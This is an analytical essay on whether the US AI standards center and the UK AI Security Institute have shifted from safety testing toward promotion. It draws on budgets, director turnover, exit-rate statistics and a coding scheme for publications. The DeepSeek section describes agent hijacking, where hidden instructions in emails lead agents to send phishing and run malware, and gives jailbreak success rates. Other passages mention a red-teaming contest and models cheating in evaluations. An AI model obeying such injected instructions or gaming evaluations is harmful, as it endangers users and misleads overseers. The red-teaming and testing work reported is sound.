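In Britain, the Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years at a time in a spending review. Parliament then approves each year's spending through documents called Estimates, and after the financial year ends in March, the department publishes accounts of what it spent. The UK institute doesn't file its own accounts, and its department's total can change for reasons unrelated to the institute. To get the institute's own figures, an MP can submit a written question asking the minister for its budget and spending by year and, ideally, by team.

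American reporting gives only a rough idea of the institute's size, and the ratios seem to conflict. Transformer makes the British institute's funding "almost six times" the American, while the Associated Press's one-eighth, in the story that ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), implies eight times. The two sources start from different American figures:

- 8 × $10 million = $80 million, counting only the appropriation
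- just under 6 × $15 million = just under $90 million, counting the loan as well

So the two sources roughly agree about Britain. Transformer's ratio would have been almost nine with a base of $10 million, and the Associated Press's would have been a little over five with a base of $15 million. Rounding, exchange rates or different financial years could explain the remaining gap.

Neither ratio shows whether the British institute's budget rose or fell after Kyle renamed it. Testing his claim that its work "won't change" would require official figures from before and after February 2025, with the new criminal misuse team shown separately. His claim could hold if that team, however large, came with its own money, but not if it took staff and computing time from tests for chemical and biological dangers.

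### Level and composition

Mission conversion concerns how a body divides its budget among activities, but most published figures give only the total.

An agency's total funding can rise while its research funding falls, as happened at NIST. Its total funding rose about 60%, from $1,157 million in 2025 to $1,847 million in 2026. According to Gates and Szakal, funding for its laboratory research fell by $13 million over the same period. Nearly all of the increase was for projects that members of Congress had added, many of them for outside organisations.

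The same can happen inside the center. The center doesn't publish its real figures, so this example uses invented ones. It receives $10 million in each of three years. In the first year, it spends 70% on evaluation, 20% on guidelines and standards, and 10% on promotion. By the third year, evaluation has fallen to 30% and promotion has grown to 50%, making promotion the largest activity, while guidelines and standards still get 20%.

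| Published line | What a reader would find in the third year | Does it reveal the shift? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's account totals | No change caused by the center | No |
| Explanatory statement | The same $10 million for "research, standards, and testing" | No |
| NIST's AI line | No change caused by the center | No |
| Program changes in the request | No entry, since the total is flat | No |
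| Spending by type, such as salaries and equipment | Perhaps less computing and more travel | Barely |
| Published evaluation reports | Fewer of them | Yes, but a halt in publication would look the same |
| Contract and grant notices | Some recipients and purposes | Partly |

The program changes line is the most frustrating because NIST uses it to explain in detail what it wants money for, but only for increases and decreases. A flat budget therefore gets the least explanation, and the center's budget was flat for three years.

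Figures for spending by type are hardly more useful. In the 2027 request, the table for the AI increase combines AI, quantum science and biotechnology. It shows that payments for miscellaneous services from outside the government rose from $8.6 million in 2025 to $62.7 million in 2026, but it doesn't show which field the money was for or whether it paid for evaluation or promotion.

A rising total can also hide the shift by limiting the disruption it causes. If the center's budget doubled to $20 million and the evaluation share fell from 70% to 30%, evaluation would still have $6 million instead of $7 million. Few testers would lose their jobs, and the center could truthfully announce record funding. An observer needs both numbers, because the share alone would suggest a conversion while the amount alone would show little change. If evaluation keeps its money while spending on promotion grows,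 the change is still layering.

A request for more money at least forces NIST to explain itself. The center's $16 million increase has two parts: $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, to find their capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats, and $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". (The $11 million for testing is separate from the existing base, which happens to be the same size. The House Science Committee's briefing runs them together.)

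NIST uses the language of the March slides to justify the whole increase, citing "global adoption of American AI" and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The items listed under that justification are mostly tests, including tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and the new posts are mainly for scientists, engineers and other technical specialists. The consortium had the same mismatch between promotional aims and technical work.

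The $5 million is harder to classify. The evaluations it pays for partly test whether a model has the right values, and NIST wants to use the results to promote models that do. NIST also wants the American center's work to cover freedom of speech, which Kyle excluded from the British institute's work. If this item grew at the expense of tests for dangerous capabilities, the center could convert to a different mission while still spending all of its money on "evaluation". It's therefore best to report this item separately.

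Even so, the request as a whole would probably not reduce the share of money that goes to testing. If 70% of the existing $11 million goes to evaluation, adding the $11 million for rapid testing brings the total to $18.7 million out of $27 million, or 69%. If the $5 million also counts as evaluation, the share is 88%. If only 30% of the existing money goes to evaluation, the request would raise the share to at least 53%.

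This request should lower an observer's estimate that the center has been converted. Suppose the March slides had raised that estimate from 30% to about 52%. If three in ten converted centers and six in ten unconverted ones would ask for money mainly for testing, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the estimate falls to about 35%. I would not put much more weight on the request than that, since an administration loses nothing by asking for money that Congress may not provide. An enacted budget with the same division would be much stronger evidence.

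In its request, NIST also set a target of eight published reports on tests of frontier models in 2027 if it gets the increase, and four if it doesn't. Both numbers will be hard to reach if the halt in publication continues. The center could then spend all $11 million on testing, as promised, without outsiders seeing any results.

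## Who leads, who leaves and who is hired

The US center had three heads between April and July 2026 and still had no permanent director on 8 November. All three were scientists or engineers, and the center had spent the preceding months trying to recruit people to test AI models, so the instability doesn't by itself indicate a change of mission.

### The director's post

FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* lists the leadership team of April 2024, which is the best baseline. Elizabeth Kelly was the director and Elham Tabassi the chief technology officer. One of the five newcomers, Paul Christiano, became head of AI safety. He had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Two others were academics, from Stanford and the University of Southern California, and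 two already worked for the Biden administration. None of the five came directly from a defence or intelligence agency.

Kelly left in early 2025, soon after Trump took office. New presidents often bring in new people, so her exit alone is very weak evidence about the center's mission.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, became director and lost the job four days later. According to Transformer, the White House removed him, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing he had worked at Anthropic. Neither account includes an official explanation.

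The center tests Anthropic's models, which is a reasonable ground for objecting to a director from the company. But the same objection would apply, at least to some extent, to Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and kept his post. The removal therefore probably reflects the White House's feelings about Anthropic in particular. It also shows that the White House was watching the appointment closely, which bears on the center's independence more than on its purpose. Whoever chose Burns picked a researcher from a leading AI laboratory, which would be an odd choice for someone who wanted the center to focus on promoting sales.

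The accounts also differ on whether he was fired or resigned. The Associated Press story on ABC News describes him as "hired and then fired within days", while MeriTalk reports that he was asked to resign and counts him among the directors who resigned. Anyone who compiles exits from official records will have the same problem, because a forced resignation can look the same as a voluntary one.

Chris Fall took over later that month. He has a doctorate in neuroscience, spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research, and ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He then worked at MITRE and, just before his appointment, as an adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* quotes the Commerce Department as saying it chose him because he had the "scientific leadership needed to ensure America leads the world in evaluating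 frontier AI models". The department also mentioned technical standards, but not adoption, which NIST had listed first among the center's focus areas a few weeks earlier.

Fall resigned after three months, and a Commerce spokesperson confirmed it on 20 July. The department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports that an official said the appointment was interim from the outset, which would mean that the center's only permanent director in 2026 served for four days. The official may be right, but had an obvious motive to make an awkward departure look planned, and the department's praise for Fall in April doesn't mention a temporary role.

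Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head. According to Bennet, he had already spent some weeks assessing candidates, and Commerce officials expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks". Nearly sixteen weeks after Fall left, the Associated Press reported that Raman was still doing both jobs. On 24 November, NIST's page for the center listed no director, but it listed no other staff either, so this is only weak evidence that the post was still unfilled.

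Even if the vacancy is not evidence of a change in mission, it leaves the center without a full-time head to argue for its budget and staff, since Raman also has the rest of NIST to run. Meanwhile, according to the Associated Press, the administration had asked some of the center's officials to report informally to the White House.

### What stayed the same

By July 2026 the center had changed its name once and its director at least three times, but Christiano was still its head of AI safety, according to Transformer. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it continued to test and study frontier models as it always had. Transformer argues that other officials had sidelined the center, but a body can lose influence over decisions and still do the same work.

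Christiano is a useful person to watch because a specialist in whether AI systems stay under human control has little to contribute to a promotion agency. He is also well known and could easily find work elsewhere. While he was in charge of AI safety, it was hard to argue that the center had entirely abandoned its founding purpose. But his presence did not prove that the center had kept that purpose, because one respected person can lend a body credibility even after most of the work around him has changed.

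In September he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation describes him in the present tense as a senior technical adviser at the center, whereas Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) uses the past tense, "served as". The foundation says he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

If the foundation's description is accurate, the center still employs its best-known safety researcher but can't use him for its main work. Neither a headcount nor an exit rate would show this, so an observer should record recusals, long leave and changes of title as well as departures. The word "adviser" may mark a step down from "head of AI safety", although neither announcement mentions a change of role.

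In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he is joining because he considers the risk of losing control of advanced AI acute, thinks the industry is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level, and believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly. He doesn't mention the center. The statement gives no grounds for reading his move as a protest against a change of mission. It isn't reassuring either, because someone who may still be on the government's payroll has good reason to say nothing.

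Other posts did change hands. Mara Quintero Campbell was acting chief of staff in April 2024, and by March 2026 NIST described Andrew Kane as chief of staff. The Associated Press also mentions departures from the center but gives no number. CNA reports a plan to move three senior officials to the White House but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether the center would lose testers, managers or both.

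### The British institute and its director from GCHQ

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, but doesn't give a total. Transformer puts its workforce at more than three times that of the US center, which allows only a rough estimate of the American number. If the British total were 150, for example, the US center would have fewer than 50 people. The British institute also reports funding of £66 million a year, which is probably enough to explain the difference in size without any difference in purpose.

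Its leaders come from several professions.

| Person | Role | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Head of the governance team at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield | Chief scientist; research director | Between them, team leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford |
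| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor and entrepreneur |

Beaumont took over in September 2025, seven months after Peter Kyle replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. A suspicious reader could conclude from these two changes that the government was turning a scientific institute into an arm of the intelligence services. That would also be mission conversion, but of a different kind from the shift to promotion that people fear in the American case.

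However, the intelligence background fits the original work rather well. Testing whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon requires knowledge that governments often keep secret, and people who have worked in intelligence are used to handling it. The connection also predates the institute's new name, since the taskforce that became the institute listed the director of GCHQ among its advisers in its first progress report, in September 2023, alongside the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio is still on the institute's advisory board, which still includes people from both machine learning and national security.

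Beaumont's appointment would therefore have been nearly as likely without a conversion as with one. A run of similar appointments would be stronger evidence. If former intelligence officers also replaced Irving and Summerfield, or if the institute stopped hiring people to study whether AI systems behave as intended, the staff would no longer match the research areas on its website. Its scientific leaders currently come from the laboratories and universities that do this research.

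### Four measures

Individual careers make good stories, but they are a poor basis for comparing one year with another. Four measures are more systematic.

| Measure | How to work it out | What to record beside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exit rate | Departures in a year divided by average headcount, compared with earlier years | Each person's job, and whether they resigned, were dismissed, transferred or reached the end of a term |
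| Length of vacancy | Days from an exit until a permanent successor starts | Who is covering the post, and whether full-time |
| Origin of replacements | Last job and longest career, sorted into categories fixed in advance | The origin of the person who left |
| Skills in job advertisements | Share of listed duties that involve evaluation, guidance or promotion | What the new employee would evaluate, and for what purpose |

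Calculating the exit rate requires a list of staff. NIST gives some employees their own web pages, and an observer can build a rough list from dated copies of those pages. People also announce new jobs on professional networking sites. Both methods overrepresent senior staff and miss those who leave quietly, so the observer should use the same method for the baseline year and the year in question.

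Vacancies are easier to measure, but their length doesn't show how the post is being covered. The American post had been vacant for 111 days when the Associated Press reported on it on 8 November. The British institute had had an interim director for about ten months by July 2026. It looks less stable by this measure alone, even though Beaumont leads it as his job while Raman is covering for the missing American director on top of his own work.

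In the American case, the backgrounds of the replacements are evidence against conversion. An administration that wanted the center to sell American AI might well have chosen a lobbyist, an investor or an expert in export promotion. It chose an AI researcher, a neuroscientist with long experience of managing government research, and an engineering professor. But classifying people by background involves judgment. Fall could count as a government scientist for his longest career, a nonprofit executive for his three years at MITRE, or a political adviser for his last job. An observer who has already formed a view of the center can usually find a category that supports it.

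Job advertisements are perhaps the most underused source. They are dated and describe future work in some detail, and the employer has to pay whoever it hires. In December 2025 the center advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. On skills alone, this is a job at a testing body, since eight of the nine duties listed in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* concern evaluating AI systems or improving evaluation methods. The ninth is explaining AI to technical and non-technical audiences.

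The purpose is less clear. The new scientist would join the Applied Systems team, which studies how AI performs in practice. The team aims to speed up innovation, help protect the country and "support the adoption of reliable AI". Adoption was therefore already among one team's stated aims more than three months before the March presentation made it the center's first focus area. The advertised work also includes finding where AI systems fail in workplaces and particular industries, which would be useful to buyers but is quite different from testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

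A center could therefore convert while still hiring evaluators, by giving them different things to evaluate, which is why the last column of the table matters. One advertisement from one team isn't enough to tell whether this has happened, and other teams may have been hiring for tests of dangerous capabilities at the same time. Smith (2026) reported in March, in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, that the center was inviting experts in security, testing and standards to express interest in working there, which suggests a broader search.

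Government job titles can be misleading. The official title of the December post was "IT Specialist (AI)", so a search for AI safety jobs could easily have missed it.

### How many exits are too many?

Small bodies have noisy exit rates. Take an invented unit of 30 people, of whom 15% usually leave in a year. The expected number of exits is 30 × 0.15 = 4.5. If each person decides independently, the chance of exactly k exits is

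P(k) = C(30, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(30 − k)

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 30. Adding up the chances for eight exits and above gives about 7%. A unit where nothing at all has changed will therefore lose eight or more people roughly once every 14 years. An observer who watched ten such units, one for each member of the international network, would have about an even chance of seeing it happen somewhere in any given year.

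Now suppose that conversion doubles the exit rate to 30%.

| Exits in a year | Chance of at least this many at the usual 15% | Chance at 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 29% | 92% |
| 8 | 7% | 72% |
| 10 | 1% | 41% |

No exit threshold works well in a single year. A threshold of six exits would cause a false alarm in almost three years out of ten, while a threshold of ten would miss a doubled exit rate more than half the time.

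It's better to use the actual number of exits than a threshold. Exactly eight exits are about 3.6 times as likely at an exit rate of 30% as at 15%, which would raise a starting estimate of the probability of conversion from 30% to about 61%. This is fairly strong evidence, but it depends entirely on the assumption that an unconverted unit's exit rate stays at 15%. If a new president or better offers from AI companies would have raised that rate to 25% anyway, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.94 and the estimate only drops to 29%.

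People also don't leave independently of one another. A team leader who joins a company may take three colleagues along, which can make an ordinary year look alarming. The real chance of eight exits in an unchanged unit is therefore probably higher than 7%.

More years of data make it easier to tell a real rise in departures from chance. If the unit lost eight people a year for three years, the total would be 24 against an expected 13.5, and the chance of at least that many at the usual rate is about 0.3%. But the unit's work could change a great deal in those three years. Longer records also don't rule out a steady outside cause, such as higher pay elsewhere.

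For a small body, it is often more useful to look at who left than at how many. Eight exits spread across the unit could be bad luck, but eight from a ten-person team that tested for biological dangers would be far more worrying. The observer should choose which team to watch beforehand, because in a unit with several teams, one will often have unusually many exits by chance.

### Elections and pay

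In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied how a new president affects departures from the civil service. They used personnel records for millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011, a period in which the White House changed party three times. Presidential elections increased departures among senior career staff, and the increase was concentrated at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that vacancies at the top led the executives just below to stay longer, in the hope of promotion.

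The Biden administration founded the US center as an AI safety institute, so more senior staff than usual could be expected to leave in 2025, whatever Trump later did with it. Some people leave because they expect to lose influence, before anyone has changed their work. The fair comparison for the center's 2025 departures is therefore with departures from similar agencies in the first year of an opposing president, not with its own record under Biden.

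Elections can't explain the turnover in the director's post in 2026, because Burns and Fall both took the job more than a year into Trump's term and both left within the same year. A quarrel with Anthropic and a temporary appointment might explain it. The study is also an imperfect guide to the center's technical staff, because many civil servants plan a whole career in government, while an AI researcher may come for only two or three years.

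Short stays may be part of the plan. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop reports that he wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty". If the center hires on those terms, its normal exit rate will be high, and regular departures will mean the system is working as intended.

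Pay is a serious alternative to conversion as an explanation for a rise in the exit rate, but only if the gap between government and company salaries widened or the number of jobs at AI companies suddenly increased. A constant gap would have affected exits in earlier years too. A widening gap should also draw technical staff away from the British institute, which recruits from the same companies, so pay would be the better explanation if exits rose at both bodies at once. If they rose only at the US center, American politics or a change in its work would be more likely.

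What a center does with vacant posts often reveals more than why people left. A center that is losing people to better pay will try to hire others with the same skills, perhaps slowly and at a higher salary, but its managers have no reason to do that if the mission is changing, and can leave the posts empty or advertise for something else. The obvious case to follow is who takes over Christiano's work on evaluations. If NIST hires another specialist in keeping AI systems under control, the center will have lost one person's expertise. Giving the post to someone who studies barriers to adoption would be much better evidence of conversion than Christiano's move to OpenAI's board.

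## What the body publishes: evaluation, guidance and promotion

Since June 2025 the US center has published five evaluations of Chinese models and one item about its tests of American ones. Its two earlier evaluations both covered American models. The shift could mean that a body founded to check America's AI industry now promotes it, but the center publishes only a small part of its testing, and most of the rest probably concerns American models.

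### A coding scheme

To compare publications from different years, an observer needs a coding scheme, which is a fixed set of categories with rules for sorting documents into them. Six categories cover most of what these bodies publish.

| Code | What belongs in it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation of domestic models | Test results for models from the body's own country | Joint American and British tests of OpenAI's o1, December 2024 |
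| Evaluation of foreign models | Test results for models from elsewhere | Tests of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, September 2025 |
| Safety research | Findings about how AI systems fail, or new ways of testing them | A post on models that cheat in evaluations |
| Technical guidance | Advice on good practice for developers or testers | The November 2026 draft on measuring uplift |
| Standards work | Efforts to agree common specifications | The AI Agent Standards Initiative |
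| Promotion | Work meant to increase adoption, sales or national standing | A buyers' guide to American models (invented) |

Announcements of agreements, meetings and vacancies go in a separate group, since they describe the body and its partners rather than its work.

Many documents mix testing with promotion, so the coder gives each one a main code and, where needed, a promotional flag. The main code depends on what the authors did. The flag applies if the headline, an official's quotation or the stated aim refers to increasing adoption, sales or national standing. The coder chooses promotion as the main code only if little would remain without the promotional parts.

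NIST combined standards work with promotion when it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. In its announcement, it promised research on agent security and support for open-source protocols, but it also spoke of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" and planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption.

The center's project to reduce barriers to AI agents in healthcare, finance and education is harder to classify. GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* quotes Stevie Bergman, the center's head of applied systems, who wants organisations to be able to work out which system is "best for my use cases". Tests that a hospital can run before buying a system would count as guidance with a flag, while a plan for getting hospitals to buy more AI would count as promotion.

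Two further rules prevent most of the remaining errors. When an evaluation includes models from several countries, the coder bases its code on the model it is mainly about and lists the others separately. A document counts only if the center is one of its authors. NIST's general list of AI news mixes the center's work with other items, such as a model that finds escape routes in a burning building and a $500 million award to a company called SandboxAQ, and counting that award alone would make the center look like an investment agency.

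Under the rule about authors, one document can count while a closely related one doesn't. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a NIST report on a workshop about AI incidents. That report shouldn't count without evidence that the center wrote it. The separate practices for incidents during training and evaluation do count, because the center developed them with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

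### Agreement between two coders

Two people should code the documents separately. Before they start, a third person should remove the dates and replace "SI" with "AI" so that the coders can't easily tell which administration a text comes from. For the main code, the third person should also remove officials' quotations.

Simple agreement exaggerates how well the coders did because they will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

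κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people check 20 documents for the promotional flag. Both flag 4 and both leave 12 unflagged. Of the other 4, 3 are flagged only by the first coder and 1 only by the second. They agree on 16 documents, or 80%. But the first flags 35% of all documents and the second 25%, so they would agree by chance on 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 57.5%. That gives κ = (0.80 − 0.575) / 0.425, or about 0.53. Many researchers would want at least 0.7 before relying on the codes, so these two should discuss their disagreements, tighten the rules and code a new set.

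Kappa can be low despite high agreement when a category is rare, as promotion is here. If one coder finds a single case in 20 documents and the other finds none, they agree on 95% of the documents, but kappa is zero. It's best to publish the agreement rate, kappa and the disputed documents.

Coders are likely to disagree about NIST's post on a contest to attack AI agents. NIST ends the post by looking forward to agents working in "economically valuable settings where security is a prerequisite". One coder could reasonably call that a stated aim of adoption, and another a polite closing remark.

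### The American count

NIST's news list for the center has 21 entries up to the beginning of May 2026. The entries are undated, but they run from newest to oldest, and other sources date several of them. For example, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) places two of the agreements in March 2026. Ten entries fall before June 2025 and eleven after, though the date of one of the ten, a post about AI agents, is slightly uncertain.

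The list omits the four posts in NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, and the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also ends before two evaluations from July 2026 and two guidance documents from that autumn. The last column of the table adds these ten items. The earlier period has no similar additions, so the comparison somewhat favours the later one.

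| Code | Before June 2025 | After, on NIST's list | After, with additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation of domestic models | 2 (40%) | 1 (14%) | 1 (6%) |
| Evaluation of foreign models | 0 | 2 (29%) | 5 (31%) |
| Safety research | 1 (20%) | 2 (29%) | 6 (38%) |
| Technical guidance | 2 (40%) | 1 (14%) | 3 (19%) |
| Standards work | 0 | 1 (14%) | 1 (6%) |
| Promotion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Total for the shares* | *5* | *7* | *16* |
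| Organisational notices | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Unclear | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| *All entries* | *10* | *11* | *21* |

The codes are based on NIST's one-sentence summaries, four of which are cut off before the subject appears, two of them because NIST later added a note at the top about the center's change of name. The domestic share before June 2025 would be anywhere from 25%, if none of the three unclear early entries were evaluations of American models, to 63%, if all of them were. No second coder has checked these codes either, so a difference of one or two documents means little.

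No document in either period has promotion as its main code. If a stricter coder gave the AI Agent Standards Initiative that code, promotion would make up 6% of the later output. At least two of the 16 later documents, the initiative and the DeepSeek evaluation, clearly deserve the promotional flag.

The change from American to Chinese models is more noticeable, but there are only eight evaluation items, three of them on American models. If their order were random, the chance that the two earliest would both be on American models would be 3/8 × 2/7, or about 11%. The change also has a known cause. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the center to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results, and an unconverted center would have had to do the same.

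The later domestic item is the weakest of the eight because it concerns the center's collaboration with American developers and may not count as an evaluation. Without it, the center has published no evaluation devoted to an American model since June 2025.

### Promotion elsewhere in the Commerce Department

Commerce has another office that openly does promotion. *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026) describes a National AI Center that the department's International Trade Administration opened in San Francisco in March 2026 to help American AI companies sell abroad. Its staff introduce the companies to vetted foreign buyers. By July, the center had also begun connecting the same companies with federal agencies.

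Readers could easily confuse the two centers, which both belong to Commerce and have similar names. The US center has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, to support evaluations of AI systems during procurement. Moksh Jawa, Commerce's chief technology officer, wants the National AI Center to work with the GSA too, and has said the center could become an "evaluative front end" for agencies' dealings with AI companies. A search for Commerce, GSA and AI evaluation would therefore find both.

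None of the National AI Center's output belongs in the count. That output would become relevant if the US center's testers started working for the National AI Center, or if the US center put its name on that office's sales material. A joint document would then need to be coded like any other, by what its authors did.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the center published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which is the best test of whether one document can be both a real evaluation and promotion. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others that the center had built with universities and federal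 agencies.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 40.0 for V3.1 | 73.5 for GPT-5; 46.9 for Opus 4 |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity tasks) | 36.7 for V3.1 | 65.6 for GPT-5; 66.7 for Opus 4 |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 about 12 times as likely to obey the attacker | Average for the frontier models tested |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests | 8% |
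| Cost of similar performance | V3.1 as the baseline | 35% less for GPT-5-mini |
| Misleading Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | American comparison models |

The security tests bear most directly on public safety. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio of 12 doesn't show how often the attacks worked. It would be the same with success rates of 60% against DeepSeek and 5% against the American models, or 1.2% and 0.1%.

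Jailbreaking means using a specially written prompt to get past a model's refusals. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives success rates for public jailbreaks of 95–100% against DeepSeek and 5–12% against the American models. Small changes in method would be unlikely to remove a gap this large.

Some of the capability figures have caused confusion. NIST says that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model on software and cyber tasks, while the news site iHLS puts the difference at up to 80%. Both can be roughly right. In the Cybench scores that NIST later published alongside those of Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 was 33.5 percentage points ahead of DeepSeek's V3.1, which means it solved 84% more tasks. Opus 4, another American frontier model, was only 6.9 points ahead of V3.1.

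The cost comparison is less robust. The center paired V3.1 with a smaller American model of similar ability, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that the evaluators acknowledged this approach's limits. MeriTalk reversed the comparison, reporting that DeepSeek cost 35% more. If the American model costs 35% less, DeepSeek costs about 54% more (1 / 0.65 = 1.54).

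The center was fairly careful about what the results meant. According to MeriTalk, it called them preliminary and said that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". It also wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". The center ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, but a company's online service may have extra filters, so its users could see different results, especially in the security tests.

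Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was much less careful. In the press release he said, "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His claim of American dominance fits the security results and most of the cyber results reasonably well, but it fits poorly with the science and general knowledge tests, on which iHLS reports that the two sides performed similarly, and with mathematics, where the American lead was slight.

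The release's main code should be "evaluation of foreign models", with the promotional flag added. Without the secretary's words, it would still contain testable findings useful to anyone considering DeepSeek. The promotion comes mainly from the choice of subject and the way officials presented it, and did not require testers to change any results. The government chose a foreign rival and compared it with the best American products, and a cabinet member drew the commercial conclusion.

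One finding is about competition. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The starting point was low because R1 came out that month, and a growing market share isn't a fault in a model. But the figure does help show how many people the security problems could affect.

### Would the center publish an unwelcome result?

An evaluation written only to promote American AI should never favour the competition. Later reports did.

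NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, found that the newer model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This reversed the previous autumn's cost finding. The release does not quote Lutnick.

The center found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with about two months based on DeepSeek's own figures. Part of the difference came from tasks that DeepSeek could not have seen in advance. The center says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand, which makes it harder to pick only those that favour American models.

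The eight-month figure comes from a method borrowed from school testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

P(success) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The center then converts abilities into a score on which 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a large lead that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 13 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

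CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but cites a share price from 17 July, so it came out after the administration had reportedly halted such reports. It contains more findings favorable to China. The center judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. The center also used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to help build working exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

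A separate study by the UK institute also provides an outside check on the center's estimates. The center found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were level with those of Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. The UK institute found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were similar in cyber capability to closed models released four to seven months before them, a smaller gap than it had measured through most of 2025. The center's estimate for GLM-5.2 is at the lower end of the British range, and it would probably be larger than the British estimate if the center had been exaggerating the American lead.

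The center also publishes research on weaknesses in American companies' models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. The center worked on the analysis with the UK institute, the security company Gray Swan and several AI laboratories. The post doesn't rank the models by name, so it reflects badly on the industry more than on any one company.

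### The British count

The blog of the UK institute, which calls itself AISI, is a more complete record than NIST's list. It has 97 posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026, including 25 from before the name change on 14 February 2025. A shorter scheme is enough for these posts.

| Type of post | Before the change of name | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation of named models | 2 (8%) | 8 (11%) |
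| Research, tools and guidance | 13 (52%) | 48 (67%) |
| Partnerships, grants and other organisational news | 10 (40%) | 16 (22%) |
| Promotion | 0 | 0 |

A second coder could easily reclassify five or six posts, because the boundary between research and organisational news is blurry. The closest thing to promotion is a February 2026 pilot study that the institute ran with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI increases workers' productivity. The study measured an economic benefit but didn't advertise a product.

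Sorting evaluations into domestic and foreign models doesn't work for Britain, because nearly all the leading models are foreign. Sorting them by the developer's country is more useful. Of the eight later evaluations, six concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic and two concern Chinese models, which is close to the reverse of the US center's published record.

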